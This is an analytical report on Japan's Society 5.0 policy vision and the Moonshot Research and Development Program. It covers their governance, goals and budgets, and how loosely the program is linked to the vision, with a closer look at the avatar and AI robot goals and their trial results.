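# Japan's Moonshot Program and the Society 5.0 policy vision

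## What Society 5.0 and the Moonshot Program are

Society 5.0 is the Japanese government's name for the human-centred society it hopes to build next, which would merge cyberspace (the world of data and computation) with physical space so that the economy grows while social problems get solved. The Cabinet adopted the idea in January 2016. The Moonshot Research and Development Program, or Moonshot Program, which the government launched in December 2018, is more concrete. It funds high-risk research towards ten long-term goals, nine of them with a deadline of 2050. The same council, chaired by the prime minister, drafted the plan behind Society 5.0 and started the Moonshot Program.

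### The Basic Plans and CSTI

Japan has guided its science policy through five-year Basic Plans since 1996, under the Science and Technology Basic Law of 1995. Each plan is a Cabinet decision that sets out what the state wants from research, universities and industry, and it often includes a spending target. For the 5th plan, which covered fiscal 2016 to 2020, The Japan Times (2016) gave the target as 26 trillion yen, or 1 percent of gross domestic product each year. In *The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2016), the Government of Japan acknowledged that it had not met its research investment targets since the 2nd plan.

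The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), which sits in the Cabinet Office, does the drafting. The government formed it in 2014 by reorganising an older science council. MEXT (2017), the education and science ministry, recorded how the 5th plan came about: the prime minister formally asked CSTI for advice, CSTI set up an expert panel that worked for a year, and the council gave its answer in December 2015. Since the prime minister also chairs CSTI, the prime minister in effect put a question to a body under the prime minister's own lead and then took the answer to Cabinet. The Cabinet adopted the plan on 22 January 2016, and it took effect on 1 April, as Harayama and Takegami (2016) note in *The 5th Japan's Science and Technology Basic Plan Summary*. (Dates of 2018 and 2019 for the Cabinet decision also circulate. Both are wrong, and the first is a misprint in MEXT's own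 account.)

### Where the name comes from

The number 5.0 marks the new society as the successor to four earlier ones, based on hunting and gathering, farming, industry and information. The 5th plan describes this scheme in a single footnote. Its main text mostly discusses the "super smart society", which the Government of Japan defined as one where people receive the goods and services they need, when they need them and in the right amount, whatever their age, gender, region or language. "Society 5.0" was at first the name of the campaign to create that society, though the two terms already appear as equivalents in a heading in the same chapter. Later official usage has dropped the distinction.

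Other countries had similar slogans at the time. The Japanese government cited Germany's "Industry 4.0", the American "Advanced Manufacturing Partnership" and "Made in China 2025", all of them efforts to bring networked computing into factories. It argued that Japan, with few births and many old people, also needed the technology in health care, transport and public services.

The claim to be human-centred has a slightly odd history. On its page *Society 5.0*, the Cabinet Office quotes the 5th plan as having proposed "a human-centered society" that reconciles economic development with the solution of social problems. Those words are not in the passage where the plan defines the super-smart society, which is about delivering services precisely. By 2017 the government's annual science strategy did have the human-centred wording, and it has been the standard definition since. (The 6th plan,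 of 2021, kept it and added resilience and well-being.)

The Cabinet Office promises that in Society 5.0, growth will not come at the expense of solving social problems, and that individual citizens will "play a central role in decision-making" as society is redesigned. It does not describe a procedure for involving citizens, so for now the second promise is better read as an intention than as a feature of the design.

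### The cyber-physical loop

Society 5.0 is designed as a cycle called the cyber-physical loop. As MEXT explains in *Society 5.0 Envisioned on the Frontispiece* (2023), data from the physical world accumulate in cyberspace, where AI analyses them and runs simulations, and the results are used to change something in the physical world.

The Cabinet Office uses a trip as its everyday example. Its Japanese diagrams, *新たな価値の事例* ("examples of new value"), start with a traveller who finds route planning a chore, dislikes traffic jams, wants good food and worries that the weather might turn. The loop then runs roughly as follows.

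1. Sensors in cars supply data on the roads. Live information on weather, traffic, hotels and restaurants joins them in one database, along with the traveller's own history.
2. AI analyses all of this together. It can set the traveller's tastes against the forecast and the likely crowds, which no single one of those sources would allow.
3. The result returns to the physical world. In *Examples of Creating New Value in the Field of Mobility*, the Cabinet Office lists a sightseeing route to suit the person, a combination of shared cars and public transport, a car that drives itself, and a self-driving wheelchair for someone who could not otherwise travel alone.
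4. The journey produces fresh sensor data, and the next round of analysis starts from those.

The office expects benefits beyond the traveller as well, including lower emissions and more spending in the regions.

The information society already had sensors, databases and satellite navigation, but Society 5.0 shifts the analysis and much of the action from people to machines. *Society 5.0とは* ("What is Society 5.0?"), a set of Cabinet Office slides, illustrates the difference with examples from driving and factory work. In the information society, people go online, find information and decide what to do with it, so a driver looks up a route and then drives it. In Society 5.0, the data reach the AI without anyone asking, and the AI sends suggestions to people or instructions directly to machines, so the car drives itself. In the factory example, workers operate the robots in the information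 society, while the robots produce automatically in Society 5.0.

Society 5.0 also differs in scale. A thermostat runs a small loop of this kind, and so does a railway control system, but each works separately. The government wanted to connect such loops. CSTI's December 2015 report, the draft of the 5th plan, which the Cabinet Office published in English, names 11 systems for priority development, including energy supply, transport, manufacturing, disaster response, community care and the food chain. Ministries and companies were to improve each system separately while building a common platform, with shared data formats and interfaces, through which the systems could exchange data. The trip depends on this exchange, because a route planner cannot weigh rain against restaurant bookings without access to both kinds of data. The report also notes that once cyberspace and physical space merge,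 a cyberattack can cause physical damage.

The difference between Society 4.0 and Society 5.0 is still unclear. A navigation app that reroutes a driver around a newly detected traffic jam already does some of what the slides attribute only to Society 5.0. The Cabinet Office conceded in *目指すべき Society 5.0 の姿*, a paper on the society to aim for, that ordinary people find Society 5.0 hard to picture and that few could explain from their own experience how it differs from Society 4.0.

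### How the Moonshot Program works

CSTI decided on the Moonshot Program on 20 December 2018, and the next day the Cabinet put 100 billion yen for it into a supplementary budget, according to a Japanese report of the launch, *予算 1000億円投入 ムーンショット型研究開発制度発足* (2019). Kazuhito Hashimoto, a council member who headed the national materials science institute, had proposed it in June 2018. It replaced ImPACT, a five-year program for risky research that was about to end, and kept much of its structure. In *The basic approach for the Moonshot Research and Development Program* (2018), CSTI gave an ageing and shrinking population, natural disasters and climate change as reasons for the program. In *About Moonshot Research and Development Program*, the Cabinet Office adds the competitive reason that the European Union, the United States and China were putting far more money than Japan into research of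 this kind.

CSTI sets the goals after hearing outside experts, except for Goal 7, on health, which is set by the Headquarters for Healthcare Policy in the Prime Minister's Office. The relevant ministries then write a "research and development concept" for each goal that specifies which fields to fund. Four agencies distribute the funding: the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), the industrial technology agency NEDO, the agricultural research funder BRAIN and the medical research agency AMED. A Strategy Promotion Council of officials, researchers and people from industry monitors progress and tries to coordinate the ministries and agencies. The Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Research and Development Program* page lists the council's 20th meeting for 9 December 2026.

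An agency appoints a program director for each goal, who is responsible for the goal as a whole. Under the director, project managers each run one project. Goal 1, for example, has Norihiro Hagita of Osaka University of Arts as director and seven project managers, according to a 2026 brochure from NEDO. One manager works on avatars that serve customers remotely, another on tiny devices that patrol the inside of the body, and a third on the law that these technologies would need.

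Project managers are selected through open calls, and researchers from abroad can apply. For Goal 10, on fusion energy, a board of outside experts reviewed the written proposals, made a shortlist and interviewed candidates. JST appointed three managers in October 2024, and their research had begun by December. This account of the Goal 10 selection comes from MEXT's *国立研究開発法人科学技術振興機構令和６年度特定公募型研究開発業務（ムーンショット型研究開発）に関する報告書に付する文部科学大臣の意見* (2025), the science minister's formal opinion on JST's work in fiscal 2024. Projects can still change after selection. Under the rules of JST's 2020 call, managers refine their plans before carrying them out, and the director evaluates them. The brochure lists 14 projects for Goal 3, whose latest managers JST announced in May 2026, with a note that the titles may still change during refinement.

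The director manages these projects as a portfolio, much as an investor would, expecting some of them to fail. Risky projects must show results at checkpoints called stage gates before they go on to the next stage, and the director can reorganise the portfolio after each gate. A diagram in the Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goals for the Moonshot Research and Development Program* also shows projects leaving the program for private companies, with private money, or for the ministries' ordinary schemes, so a project that leaves early may have succeeded. MEXT noted that directors had reorganised portfolios in fiscal 2024, but the minister's opinion does not give the number of projects that grew, shrank or ended, so it is hard to judge how strict the gates are.

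### The goals and the money

CSTI set the first six goals in January 2020. Goal 7 followed that July, Goals 8 and 9 in September 2021, and the fusion goal with the supplementary budget for fiscal 2023.

| Goal | Aim (by 2050, except Goal 7) | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Freedom from the limits of body, brain, space and time, through "cybernetic avatars" that stand in for people or extend their abilities | JST |
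| 2 | Prediction of disease, and intervention, before symptoms appear | JST |
| 3 | AI robots that learn and act by themselves alongside people | JST |
| 4 | Recycling of resources to restore the global environment | NEDO |
| 5 | A sustainable food industry based on unused biological resources | BRAIN |
| 6 | A fault-tolerant, general-purpose quantum computer | JST |
| 7 | Care systems that overcome major diseases, for a life without health worries to the age of 100 (by 2040) | AMED |
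| 8 | Control of typhoons and extreme rain | JST |
| 9 | A mentally healthy and dynamic society | JST |
| 10 | Fusion energy in many uses, and a society free of resource constraints | JST |

Engineers will be able to tell whether they have a fault-tolerant quantum computer, but it is much less clear what would count as reaching Goal 9. The Cabinet Office partly addresses this by giving most of the goals narrower targets, many with a first deadline of 2030.

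The program started with 115 billion yen, made up of 100 billion in fiscal 2018 and 15 billion a year later. This was less than half a percent of the 5th plan's 26 trillion yen target for public science spending over five years. The money went into funds that can support research for up to ten years, so managers do not depend on a new budget each year. In *ムーンショット型研究開発制度* (2023), the Cabinet Office listed a further 80 billion yen from fiscal 2021 and 214.4 billion from fiscal 2023, which brings the total to 409.4 billion, more than half of it from the last instalment.

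No newer figure covers the whole program, and adding up the agencies' accounts does not produce one. JST, which handles seven of the ten goals, put its Moonshot fund at 315.5 billion yen in May 2025 (*革新的研究開発推進基金補助金交付要綱第５条に基づく公表事項*, 2025). AMED's fund is about twice that size, but it pays for vaccine and drug development as well as Goal 7, according to AMED's *革新的研究開発推進基金補助金交付要綱に基づく基本的事項の公表* (2026). The agriculture ministry has requested 5.7 billion yen for Goal 5 for fiscal 2027, compared with 0.1 billion the year before, according to MAFF's *ムーンショット型農林水産研究開発事業*.

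## What the government's plans and decisions say about the link

CSTI is behind both Society 5.0 and the Moonshot Program, but its papers mostly do not present the program as a way of reaching the vision. Some of the program's documents do not mention Society 5.0 at all. In those that do, officials sometimes justify research by what Society 5.0 needs, and sometimes use Society 5.0 to explain what a technology is. In other cases, the program merely appears in a chapter with Society 5.0 in its title. Of these, only the first gives anyone a reason to fund one project rather than another.

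### The basic approach of 2018

The current version of CSTI's founding paper on the program, partially revised in February 2020, does not contain the phrase "Society 5.0" in either the Japanese original or the provisional English translation. CSTI argued for the program by citing ageing, disasters, climate change and the shortcomings of ImPACT.

The government set up ImPACT in fiscal 2013. It invited researchers with risky ideas to apply, made the best of them program managers and let them assemble their own teams across institutions. CSTI credited these managers with some significant results in a very short time. It also found that some of the work was not daring or original enough, and it reported complaints that too few foreign researchers had taken part. The Moonshot Program was meant to correct both faults.

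The program therefore takes its way of working from a scheme more than two years older than Society 5.0. The main change was that the state would set ambitious goals first and then look for managers. That left room for a social vision, because the goals needed a purpose.

CSTI's reasons overlap with the case for Society 5.0, which also started from Japan's ageing population. This is weak evidence of a link, because almost any Japanese policy paper of those years could have begun with ageing.

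### From 25 examples to six goals

The government asked a Visionary Council of seven outside experts to propose goals. Yoshimitsu Kobayashi, chairman of Mitsubishi Chemical Holdings, led the council, and the other members included the head of Sony's computer science laboratory, two artists and a science fiction writer. According to the Cabinet Office's *Past events*, the council held four meetings between March and July 2019. The public sent in about 1,800 proposals. On 31 July the council presented 3 broad areas (an ageing society, the environment and the frontiers of science), 13 visions and 25 example goals. The examples included cyborg technology, human hibernation and terraforming, all by 2050, and the full automation of farming, forestry and fishing by 2040.

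The Visionary Council's paper did not use the phrase Society 5.0, but some of its ideas were similar. It made "human centric" the basic concept for all the goals and wanted them to be consistent with "relevant strategies and policies", which would presumably include the 5th Basic Plan. It also worked backwards from future problems to present research, a method that the Cabinet would later prescribe for Society 5.0. But the models that the council discussed were foreign: the European Union's research missions and DARPA, the American military research agency. It is also hard to see how human hibernation would follow from Society 5.0.

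The phrase "Society 5.0" came in around the turn of the year, when officials turned the examples into six draft goals. In the January 2020 draft, the Cabinet Office added a note to each goal explaining why Japan needed it. The notes for two of the six goals mention Society 5.0, in quite different ways.

For Goal 1, on avatars, the Cabinet Office wrote that Japan needed a sustainable society in which people of all ages and backgrounds could pursue varied ways of life, and put "Society 5.0" in brackets after it. This links the goal to Society 5.0 through a shared purpose, but only weakly. The description omits cyberspace, which the usual definition of Society 5.0 starts with, and the term "inclusive society" would fit it equally well.

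The argument for Goal 6, on quantum computers, is more specific. The Cabinet Office argued that realising Society 5.0 would cause an explosive rise in demand for computing, deep learning and combinatorial optimisation (finding the best of a huge number of possible arrangements, such as delivery routes), and that Japan needed another kind of computer because ordinary ones were approaching their limits. Society 5.0 does support the need for more computing power, since its cyber-physical loop depends on it. The case for quantum computers is weaker, because the Cabinet Office claimed only that a large one could handle some of the hard tasks efficiently and did not show that deep learning was one of them.

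The Cabinet Office's note for Goal 3, on AI robots, does not mention Society 5.0. This is surprising, because a robot that senses its surroundings, learns and then acts would fit easily into the cyber-physical loop. The Cabinet Office justified the goal by citing the shrinking workforce, the need for machines that can work where people cannot, such as on the Moon, and the trouble that deep learning has with unfamiliar events. The notes for Goals 2, 4 and 5 do not mention Society 5.0 either.

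CSTI adopted the six goals on 23 January 2020. The Cabinet Office explained the decision later that month in a set of slides under the motto "Moonshot for Human Well-being". The overview slide lists problems in each of the three areas. Under ageing, these include the shrinking workforce and longer lives, and under the environment, global warming and plastic in the sea. Society 5.0 appears only in the frontier area, where the growing demand for computing that it will create is one of the problems that require a breakthrough. The slide doesn't mention it under ageing or the environment, although these are the kind of social problems Society 5.0 is meant to solve.

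In the decision papers, the most direct link between avatars and the vision is a footnote to Goal 1 in the same slides. It defines cybernetic avatars and adds that the aim is for them to operate freely in the cyber-physical space of the Society 5.0 era. The footnote describes what avatars would do once that era arrives, and does not claim that they would help bring it about. If anything, avatars would depend on the networks and data of Society 5.0 to work.

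A month later the footnote reappeared in MEXT's *【ムーンショット目標１】「2050年までに、人が身体、脳、空間、時間の制約から解放された社会を実現」研究開発構想* (2020), the ministry's research and development concept for Goal 1. MEXT copied the footnote along with the goal but did not use the phrase Society 5.0 in its own argument. It wrote that Japan faced a labour shortage and that carers, parents and older people should be able to take part in activities that suited their lives. The Cabinet Office had labelled nearly the same argument "Society 5.0" in January, but the argument does not depend on the label.

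### The 6th Basic Plan and the annual strategies

The Cabinet wrote that the purpose of the 6th Basic Plan, adopted on 26 March 2021, was to realise Society 5.0 (page 12). The Moonshot Program has a much smaller part in the plan, and two passages show how the Cabinet connected it to Society 5.0.

On page 10, the Cabinet wrote that over the previous five years government and business had mostly used computers to do existing work more efficiently, and had lacked speed and a sense of crisis in laying the groundwork for Society 5.0. It said that "for this reason" the government had built platforms for sharing data, drawn up an AI strategy and created large programs to solve social problems. Its two examples of such programs were the Moonshot Program and SIP, which funds research across ministries.

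Taken literally, this makes the Moonshot Program a remedy for slow progress towards Society 5.0, which would link the two by purpose. That reading fits the history poorly. Slow digitalisation is not among the reasons CSTI gave in 2018, and SIP dates from 2014, before Society 5.0 existed, although its second phase began in 2018. The passage looks more like a summary written afterwards, which presents the data platforms as the response to the criticism and groups the research programs with them.

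The other passage, on pages 26 and 27, concerns Goal 4, on recycling resources, and Goal 5, on food. The Cabinet promised to speed up the research and to clarify how the results would reach society. Both goals belong to a section about climate change and other global problems, whose main target is net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. One could still quote the plan as saying that they serve the vision, because the section is in a chapter called "Science, technology and innovation policy for realising Society 5.0". But these are two of the goals that the Cabinet Office had justified without mentioning Society 5.0.

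The chapter title is weak evidence of a link. The chapter runs from page 16 to page 73 of an 84-page document and covers disaster warnings, start-ups, university reform and schools, so almost anything the government did for science would fit there. The section on merging cyberspace with physical space (pages 18 to 23) is a better test, because avatars and AI robots would fit most naturally there. The Moonshot Program does not appear in that section.

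The government also issues an annual innovation strategy, which turns the five-year plan into measures for the coming year. In a strategy that MEXT (2026) circulated, apparently the one for 2025, "policy for realising Society 5.0" has become an annex. The annex has the same title and opening section as the chapter in the 6th plan, so a measure may be listed there only because the strategy kept the plan's outline. The main text deals with economic security, research strength and innovation. If the date is right, the government had moved Society 5.0 out of the main text before the 7th plan existed.

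The Cabinet Office also runs a program called BRIDGE, which helps ministries put research results into use. Its full Japanese name means roughly "program for bridging research and development and Society 5.0". The Moonshot Program has never had such an explicit tie, although CSTI could have given it a similar name in 2018, when the phrase "Society 5.0" was nearly three years old and already standard in government papers. BRIDGE's name does not show that its projects bring Society 5.0 any closer, because a name is easy to give and the Cabinet Office chose this one during the term of the 6th plan, when Society 5.0 was the heading for nearly everything.

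### The 7th Basic Plan

The Cabinet adopted the 7th Basic Plan on 27 March 2026. The phrase "Society 5.0" appears only once in its 72 pages, on page 10, where the Cabinet describes the country that Japan should become "with the previous Society 5.0 in mind". The Japanese word for "previous", 従来の, can also mean "existing", so the wording does not formally abandon Society 5.0. The plan then gives a new, two-part definition of the future society, as a prosperous, safe society with steady growth and national security, and as one in which each person can pursue well-being.

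Much of this is familiar. Society 5.0, however, treated growth and solving social problems as twin aims, while in the new plan science and technology produce growth, which then makes it possible to solve social problems. The Cabinet calls this a "strong economy".

The Moonshot Program comes up in two places, neither of which concerns Society 5.0. Page 7 lists it among the achievements of thirty years of Basic Plans, along with SIP and a 10 trillion yen university endowment. On page 39 the Cabinet says that more than half of the goals have been running for over five years and that the conditions around some of them have changed a great deal, so the directors should revise their portfolios. It also says that projects must have a plan for practical use that includes who will carry it out and who will pay. Where excellent basic research has no prospect of practical use yet, the government will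 look for ways to continue it after Moonshot funding ends.

Page 39 also provides for new goals, which the Cabinet would set as needed for the fields on its list of 17 "emerging and foundational" technologies. These range from shipbuilding and hypersonic flight to quantum computing and fusion energy. The Cabinet chose them for their value to the economy, public welfare and security, and for their scientific promise. "AI and advanced robots" is on this list and also on a shorter one of six national strategic fields, so the subject of Goal 3 has gained in standing. The provision for new goals matters most for the link with Society 5.0, because a future Moonshot Goal would depend on a technology's place on the list and could be proposed without mentioning Society 5.0.

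The plan's six pillars point the same way. On its page for the plan, the Cabinet Office's *第7期科学技術・イノベーション基本計画* gives them in this order:

1. the revival of science as the basis of knowledge
2. a concentration on strategic technologies
3. closer links between science and national security
4. stronger ties among universities, business and government
5. science diplomacy
6. reform of how the government runs science policy

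Society 5.0 does not appear in the office's summary at all.

*7th Basic Plan for the Promotion of Science and Technology* (OECD, 2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, describes the change as a move away from Society 5.0. According to the entry, the 6th plan emphasised Society 5.0 as a social vision, while the 7th gives more weight to basic research, economic growth and economic security. The Japanese text supports this, since the 7th plan mentions Society 5.0 only once, in passing, while the 6th had a 58-page chapter on it. The entry is less reliable on details. It lists three pillars instead of six, attributes to the plan a philosophy of "actionable science" that has no counterpart in the Japanese text, and gives the 6th plan's title as the original name of the 7th.

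The government still pursues the idea of Society 5.0 as a policy for towns, though it no longer uses the name for its overall aim. In a passage on smart cities on page 56 of the new plan, the Cabinet promises to combine public and private data in digital twins (working models of real places in cyberspace), link databases across fields and add AI, in order to realise a "human-centred society". This is Society 5.0 in all but name. The target is for 180 local governments or regions to have smart-city services that can exchange data by 2030, up from 80 in 2025. MEXT already seems to treat the name as part of the past. Its *第7期科学技術・イノベーション基本計画について* (2026) includes a table of the earlier plans, which lists "social vision (Society 5.0)" as one stage of past policy, after larger budgets and the practical use of research.

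### Motives and money

These texts don't show what the officials had in mind. CSTI may have left Society 5.0 out of the 2018 paper because it saw no connection, or because it had drafted the vision itself and thought the connection too obvious to mention. The footnote on avatars could reflect a real design idea, or a drafter's habit of using the government's favourite phrase. Minutes and marked-up drafts would be better evidence, because the finished documents would look the same in either case.

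The government divides Moonshot money by agency and goal, and no budget line shows how much of it serves Society 5.0. The 7th plan also lacks a breakdown by social aim for its target of 60 trillion yen in government research investment over five years.

The rules for choosing and judging projects affect funding more directly. MEXT and four other government offices issued such rules for Goal 7, on health, in July 2020. Selectors are to look for bold ideas, leadership and a believable route to the 2040 goal. Outside reviewers then assess the program on ten points and each project on eleven, normally in the third and fifth years. The points include progress, private funding, international cooperation and dialogue with the public, but not contribution to Society 5.0. However, CSTI set the other nine goals but not Goal 7, and reviewers of those goals may use different criteria.

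## How avatars and AI robots were presented as parts of Society 5.0, and what tests have shown

The expert groups that proposed the first Moonshot Goals argued more strongly for a link with Society 5.0 than CSTI did when it adopted the goals. They presented their reports at a symposium on 18 December 2019, a month before CSTI's decision. Working Group 1 argued that avatars would help bring about Society 5.0. Working Group 3 made the weaker claim that the AI robot runs on the same principle as Society 5.0. Researchers have since tested both technologies, and CSTI has rewritten the 2030 targets for both.

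### Working Group 1's case for avatars

Working Group 1 set out its case in *Expanding human potential toward a society in which everyone can pursue their dreams*, which JST published in 2019.

1. Society 5.0 is a sustainable society in which people of different ages, backgrounds and values can live as they choose.
2. Many people cannot live that way, because old age, disability, caring duties or distance keep them from work and social life. The group sorted these obstacles into limits of body, brain, space and time.
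3. Cybernetic avatars can lift those limits. Someone who has to stay at home could work through a robot elsewhere, and a device on the body could make up for lost strength.
4. Avatars are therefore "one of the major pathways" to Society 5.0.

The argument that avatars are a pathway to Society 5.0 depends mostly on how the group defined the term. The group kept only the social half of the government's usual definition and named sustainability and diversity as the core values. Under that definition, almost anything that helps older or disabled people take part in society counts as a pathway, including wheelchair ramps and part-time contracts. The group did not compare avatars with cheaper measures like these, though it said the social system would have to change along with the technology.

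The Cabinet Office seems to have adopted this reading. The bracketed "Society 5.0" in its note on Goal 1 and its footnote on avatars both closely follow sentences in the group's report.

The claim that avatars can remove the limits was a forecast, and the group acknowledged that the technology was far off. Devices could transmit touch only as vibration or as warmth from a small heater, and people could use brain interfaces for simple tasks such as moving a virtual car.

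The group called the economic side of its proposal "Cybernetic Avatar Capitalism". Avatars would be a new kind of capital that people or companies could own or share. In one example, a person uses avatars to work for 30 minutes in a factory in Brazil and then for an hour in a New York shop, before attending an early meeting in Tokyo in person.

The group meant shared avatars as an answer to Thomas Piketty, the French economist whose *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) argued that wealth concentrates when returns on capital exceed economic growth. It said avatars would narrow the social divide because anyone could offer their skills anywhere. As evidence, it cited Grab and Go-Jek, two Southeast Asian internet companies that provide jobs and financial services to people without bank accounts.

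The reply only works if many people own the avatars. If a company owns them, the operators earn wages and the company earns the return on capital, which is the arrangement that worried Piketty. Grab and Go-Jek are companies of this kind, and the group thought a Japanese one might appear by 2030 to run avatars worldwide. The group also imagined a "handful of individuals" carrying out all industrial activity by operating avatars, but did not discuss who would receive the income. It admitted that the theory still needed to be worked out.

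### From the proposal to Goal 1

CSTI kept most of the group's technical aims but dropped the economic content. The table compares the proposal with the Cabinet Office's published English version of the goal.

| | Working Group 1, December 2019 | Goal 1, January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal for 2050 | Freedom from limits of body, brain, space and time, "with harmonious empowerment" | The same, without "harmonious empowerment" |
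| Name of first target | Avatar "capitalism" for diversity and inclusion | Avatar "infrastructure" for diversity and inclusion |
| First target, 2050 | Several people remotely operate many avatars and robots on large, complex tasks | The same |
| First target, 2030 | One person runs more than 10 avatars on a single task, as fast and accurately as one | The same, plus the infrastructure for it |
| Second target, 2050 | Anyone willing can raise their physical, cognitive and perceptual abilities to those of the best experts in selected fields | Anyone willing can raise them to the "top level", and a new lifestyle that society welcomes has spread |
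| Second target, 2030 | Anyone willing can extend their physical and perceptual abilities with devices | Cognitive abilities added, but only for specific tasks, plus a proposal for the new lifestyle |

Removing the word "capitalism" also removed the claim about ownership and inequality, since anybody can own infrastructure. The addition about lifestyle made social acceptance part of the goal. However, the Japanese wording is weaker than the English. It says roughly that the lifestyle should take account of social norms, which could be true of a technology that people tolerate but don't welcome.

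The group had also proposed milestones in which one person would operate more than 10 avatars by 2030 and more than 100 by 2040, on several kinds of task. The 2050 milestone was more than 1,000 avatars, but it was for an unspecified number of operators working together, so it is not a per-person figure. Of these figures, CSTI adopted only the 10 avatars per person.

### An illustration: replacing the missing workers

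The number of avatars per person matters because both groups cited Japan's labour shortage to justify avatars. The forecast they used has the working-age population falling from 75.06 million to 52.75 million by 2050, when the total population would be 101.92 million. (Group 1's report misprints the total as 10.192 million.) The following calculation is only an illustration, and neither group made it.

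The loss is 22.31 million people. If one operator with avatars did the work of ten people, each would add the work of nine, because operators would have to leave other jobs among the 52.75 million people who remain. Japan would then need 22.31 million ÷ 9, or about 2.5 million, operators.

The number of operators needed is the loss divided by one less than the number of avatars each operator runs. With five avatars per operator, it is 5.6 million. With two, it is 22.3 million, more than two fifths of the remaining working-age population. With one, avatars save no labour and help only by bringing in people who could not otherwise work.

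The calculation assumes that avatars could do all the lost work remotely. If they could do only a third of it, about 830,000 operators would be enough for that third, and Japan would still be short of 14.9 million people. The calculation also treats everyone of working age as a worker and ignores that a smaller population needs less of many things, though an older one needs more care.

The director of Goal 1 gave much more optimistic figures in Hagita (2025), *目標1「2050年までに、人が身体、脳、空間、時間の制約から解放された社会を実現」*, citing a think tank's estimate that avatars could add 5.5 trillion yen to the economy in 2030 and 68 trillion in 2050. Both figures assume that avatars spread widely.

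### What the avatar trials have shown

Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University, leads the project behind most of the field trials. Hagita's slides from September 2022 describe some early ones. Starting in March 2021, four people operated six avatars that guided visitors and explained exhibits at an amusement park. An estimated 67 percent of visitors used the avatars, and more than 70 percent of those users were satisfied and said they would use them again. In November 2021, four people each operated five avatars in a shop, mainly to tell customers where to find things. More than 75 percent of users were satisfied.

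The numbers are encouraging, but the slides do not give sample sizes, and people who choose to talk to an avatar probably like avatars more than people who walk past.

By September 2025 Ishiguro's project had run 94 trials in settings including shops, clinics and schools, according to Hagita's report of March 2026. One person had operated as many as 20 avatars, twice the number in the 2030 target. But CSTI described the task as simple in its five-year evaluation of Goal 1, and the target also required the avatars to match the speed and accuracy of a single avatar. Neither Hagita nor CSTI reported measurements of speed or accuracy, so it is unclear how close the researchers came to the target.

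The program also advertises a platform that, according to CSTI, could connect more than 100 avatars at once on different tasks, and 1,000 in simulation. The advertising uses the larger number, which sounds like the group's milestone for 2050. The best evidence that the platform is reliable comes from the 2025 World Expo in Osaka, where it ran for 12 hours a day over 184 days.

A café in Tokyo where people with severe disabilities serve customers through robots is better evidence for Group 1's original argument than any of these numbers. Kouta Minamizawa of Keio University leads the project. In 2023 the researchers showed that people could work this way for five weeks. One person can control up to five robots, or two people can share one. About 180 people have worked as operators, including in trials in other cities. Hagita's report gives the number now working as over 100 in one passage and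 over 60 in another, and some of them work only once a month. These are very small numbers compared with a shortage of 22 million. But ordinary workplaces had mostly shut these people out, and avatars helped them even when each person controlled only one robot.

Progress on extending people's abilities has been slower. Researchers recorded good brain signals from pigs 49 days after placing thin electrodes in a vein of the brain. Others got modified immune cells to find and kill marked cancer cells in a culture dish. In April 2025 Hagita said that the program's devices for use inside the body had not yet been tested in humans. A clinical trial of brain implants for patients with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, was due to start in fiscal 2025, but according to the March 2026 report, the team was still preparing for it with the medical regulator.

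Researchers have studied public acceptance less rigorously than the technology. From April 2024 to November 2025, Hagita's team worked with a research institute in Dubai to study how readily people from different cultures accept avatars, and published a paper. Another study compared how people in Japan and Spain view the bullying of avatars. Hagita's report mentions both studies but gives no results, so the main figures come from the satisfaction surveys, which don't show whether the wider public would welcome living with avatars.

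### How CSTI changed Goal 1

The program's outside evaluators gave Goal 1 the top grade, S, for results far beyond expectations. Four of its seven projects received an S and the other three an A. The project grades are not fully independent, because Hagita sat on the panel that gave them. A separate panel graded the program as a whole.

On 28 November 2025 CSTI decided to continue the goal with new targets for 2030. The aims for 2050 stayed the same. In place of one person running 10 avatars as well as one, *several* people are now to run 10 or more avatars or robots on several tasks. CSTI also replaced the general promise to extend human abilities with three narrower aims:

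- an avatar for remote work that could attract private investment
- a brain interface that helps disabled people to communicate
- a treatment, with few side effects, that uses devices or cells inside the body

The last two need only a proof of concept and money for clinical trials by 2030.

In its summary for the meeting, the Cabinet Office said that the targets had been revised upward. This is partly true, since handling several tasks is harder than handling one and the new target requires a safe, reliable system. But the new target drops the test of speed and accuracy and no longer sets a ratio of avatars to people. Ten operators with ten avatars could meet it without saving any labour. The 2021 shop trial, with four people and 20 avatars, already involved enough people and avatars to meet the new target, but it did not cover the required variety of tasks.

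Hagita also changed how the program measures its progress. The old plan was to spread avatars to 10 of 16 industries by 2030, and by 2025 the program had introduced or tested them in nine. Hagita has replaced this count with an index that weighs what avatars produce against their users' health. Considering health is reasonable, but the index will make it harder to compare the program's second five years with its first.

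### Working Group 3's case for AI robots

Working Group 3 based its argument on how Society 5.0 works. In the Cabinet Office's *Expanding frontiers through co-evolution of AI and robots* (2019), the group adapted a diagram of the cyber-physical loop from papers for the 5th Basic Plan. In its version, a robot senses and moves, then stores what happened and learns from it for the next round. An AI robot closes the loop by acting on the physical world itself, while a phone only shows its owner advice.

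AI robots fit Society 5.0 well technically, but that is a poor reason to think they would bring it about. A robot digging on the Moon would run the same loop without helping anybody live as they choose, and it wouldn't need to share data with other systems, as the loops of Society 5.0 are meant to. The group did not claim that the technical fit was enough. It gave practical reasons for the goal, such as the labour shortage, and the Cabinet Office later adopted those reasons.

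CSTI adopted the group's three targets for 2050 almost unchanged, each with a step for 2030.

| Target for 2050 | Original step for 2030 |
|---|---|
| Robots that people feel comfortable with, that match or exceed human physical abilities and that grow alongside a person | Robots that behave well under certain conditions and that over 90 percent of people feel comfortable with |
| A robot system that aims to discover important scientific principles and solutions by itself | A system that helps with such discoveries for specific problems |
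| Robots that make their own decisions where people can hardly work | Robots that work unattended, under human supervision, in specific circumstances |

The group's own vision of 2050 went further, with a robot as a "true member of the family" and robots providing home care for people at level 5, the most dependent level on Japan's scale of care needs.

The group argued for starting at once partly because it forecast that the development of AI able to learn and evolve by itself "will soon stall". It expected progress to come from developing AI and robots together. The forecast was wrong about AI, which has advanced very fast since 2019. In its evaluation of Goal 3, CSTI acknowledged that the situation had changed greatly. Developers, mostly in the United States and China, were connecting generative AI to humanoid robots and testing them in factories and warehouses.

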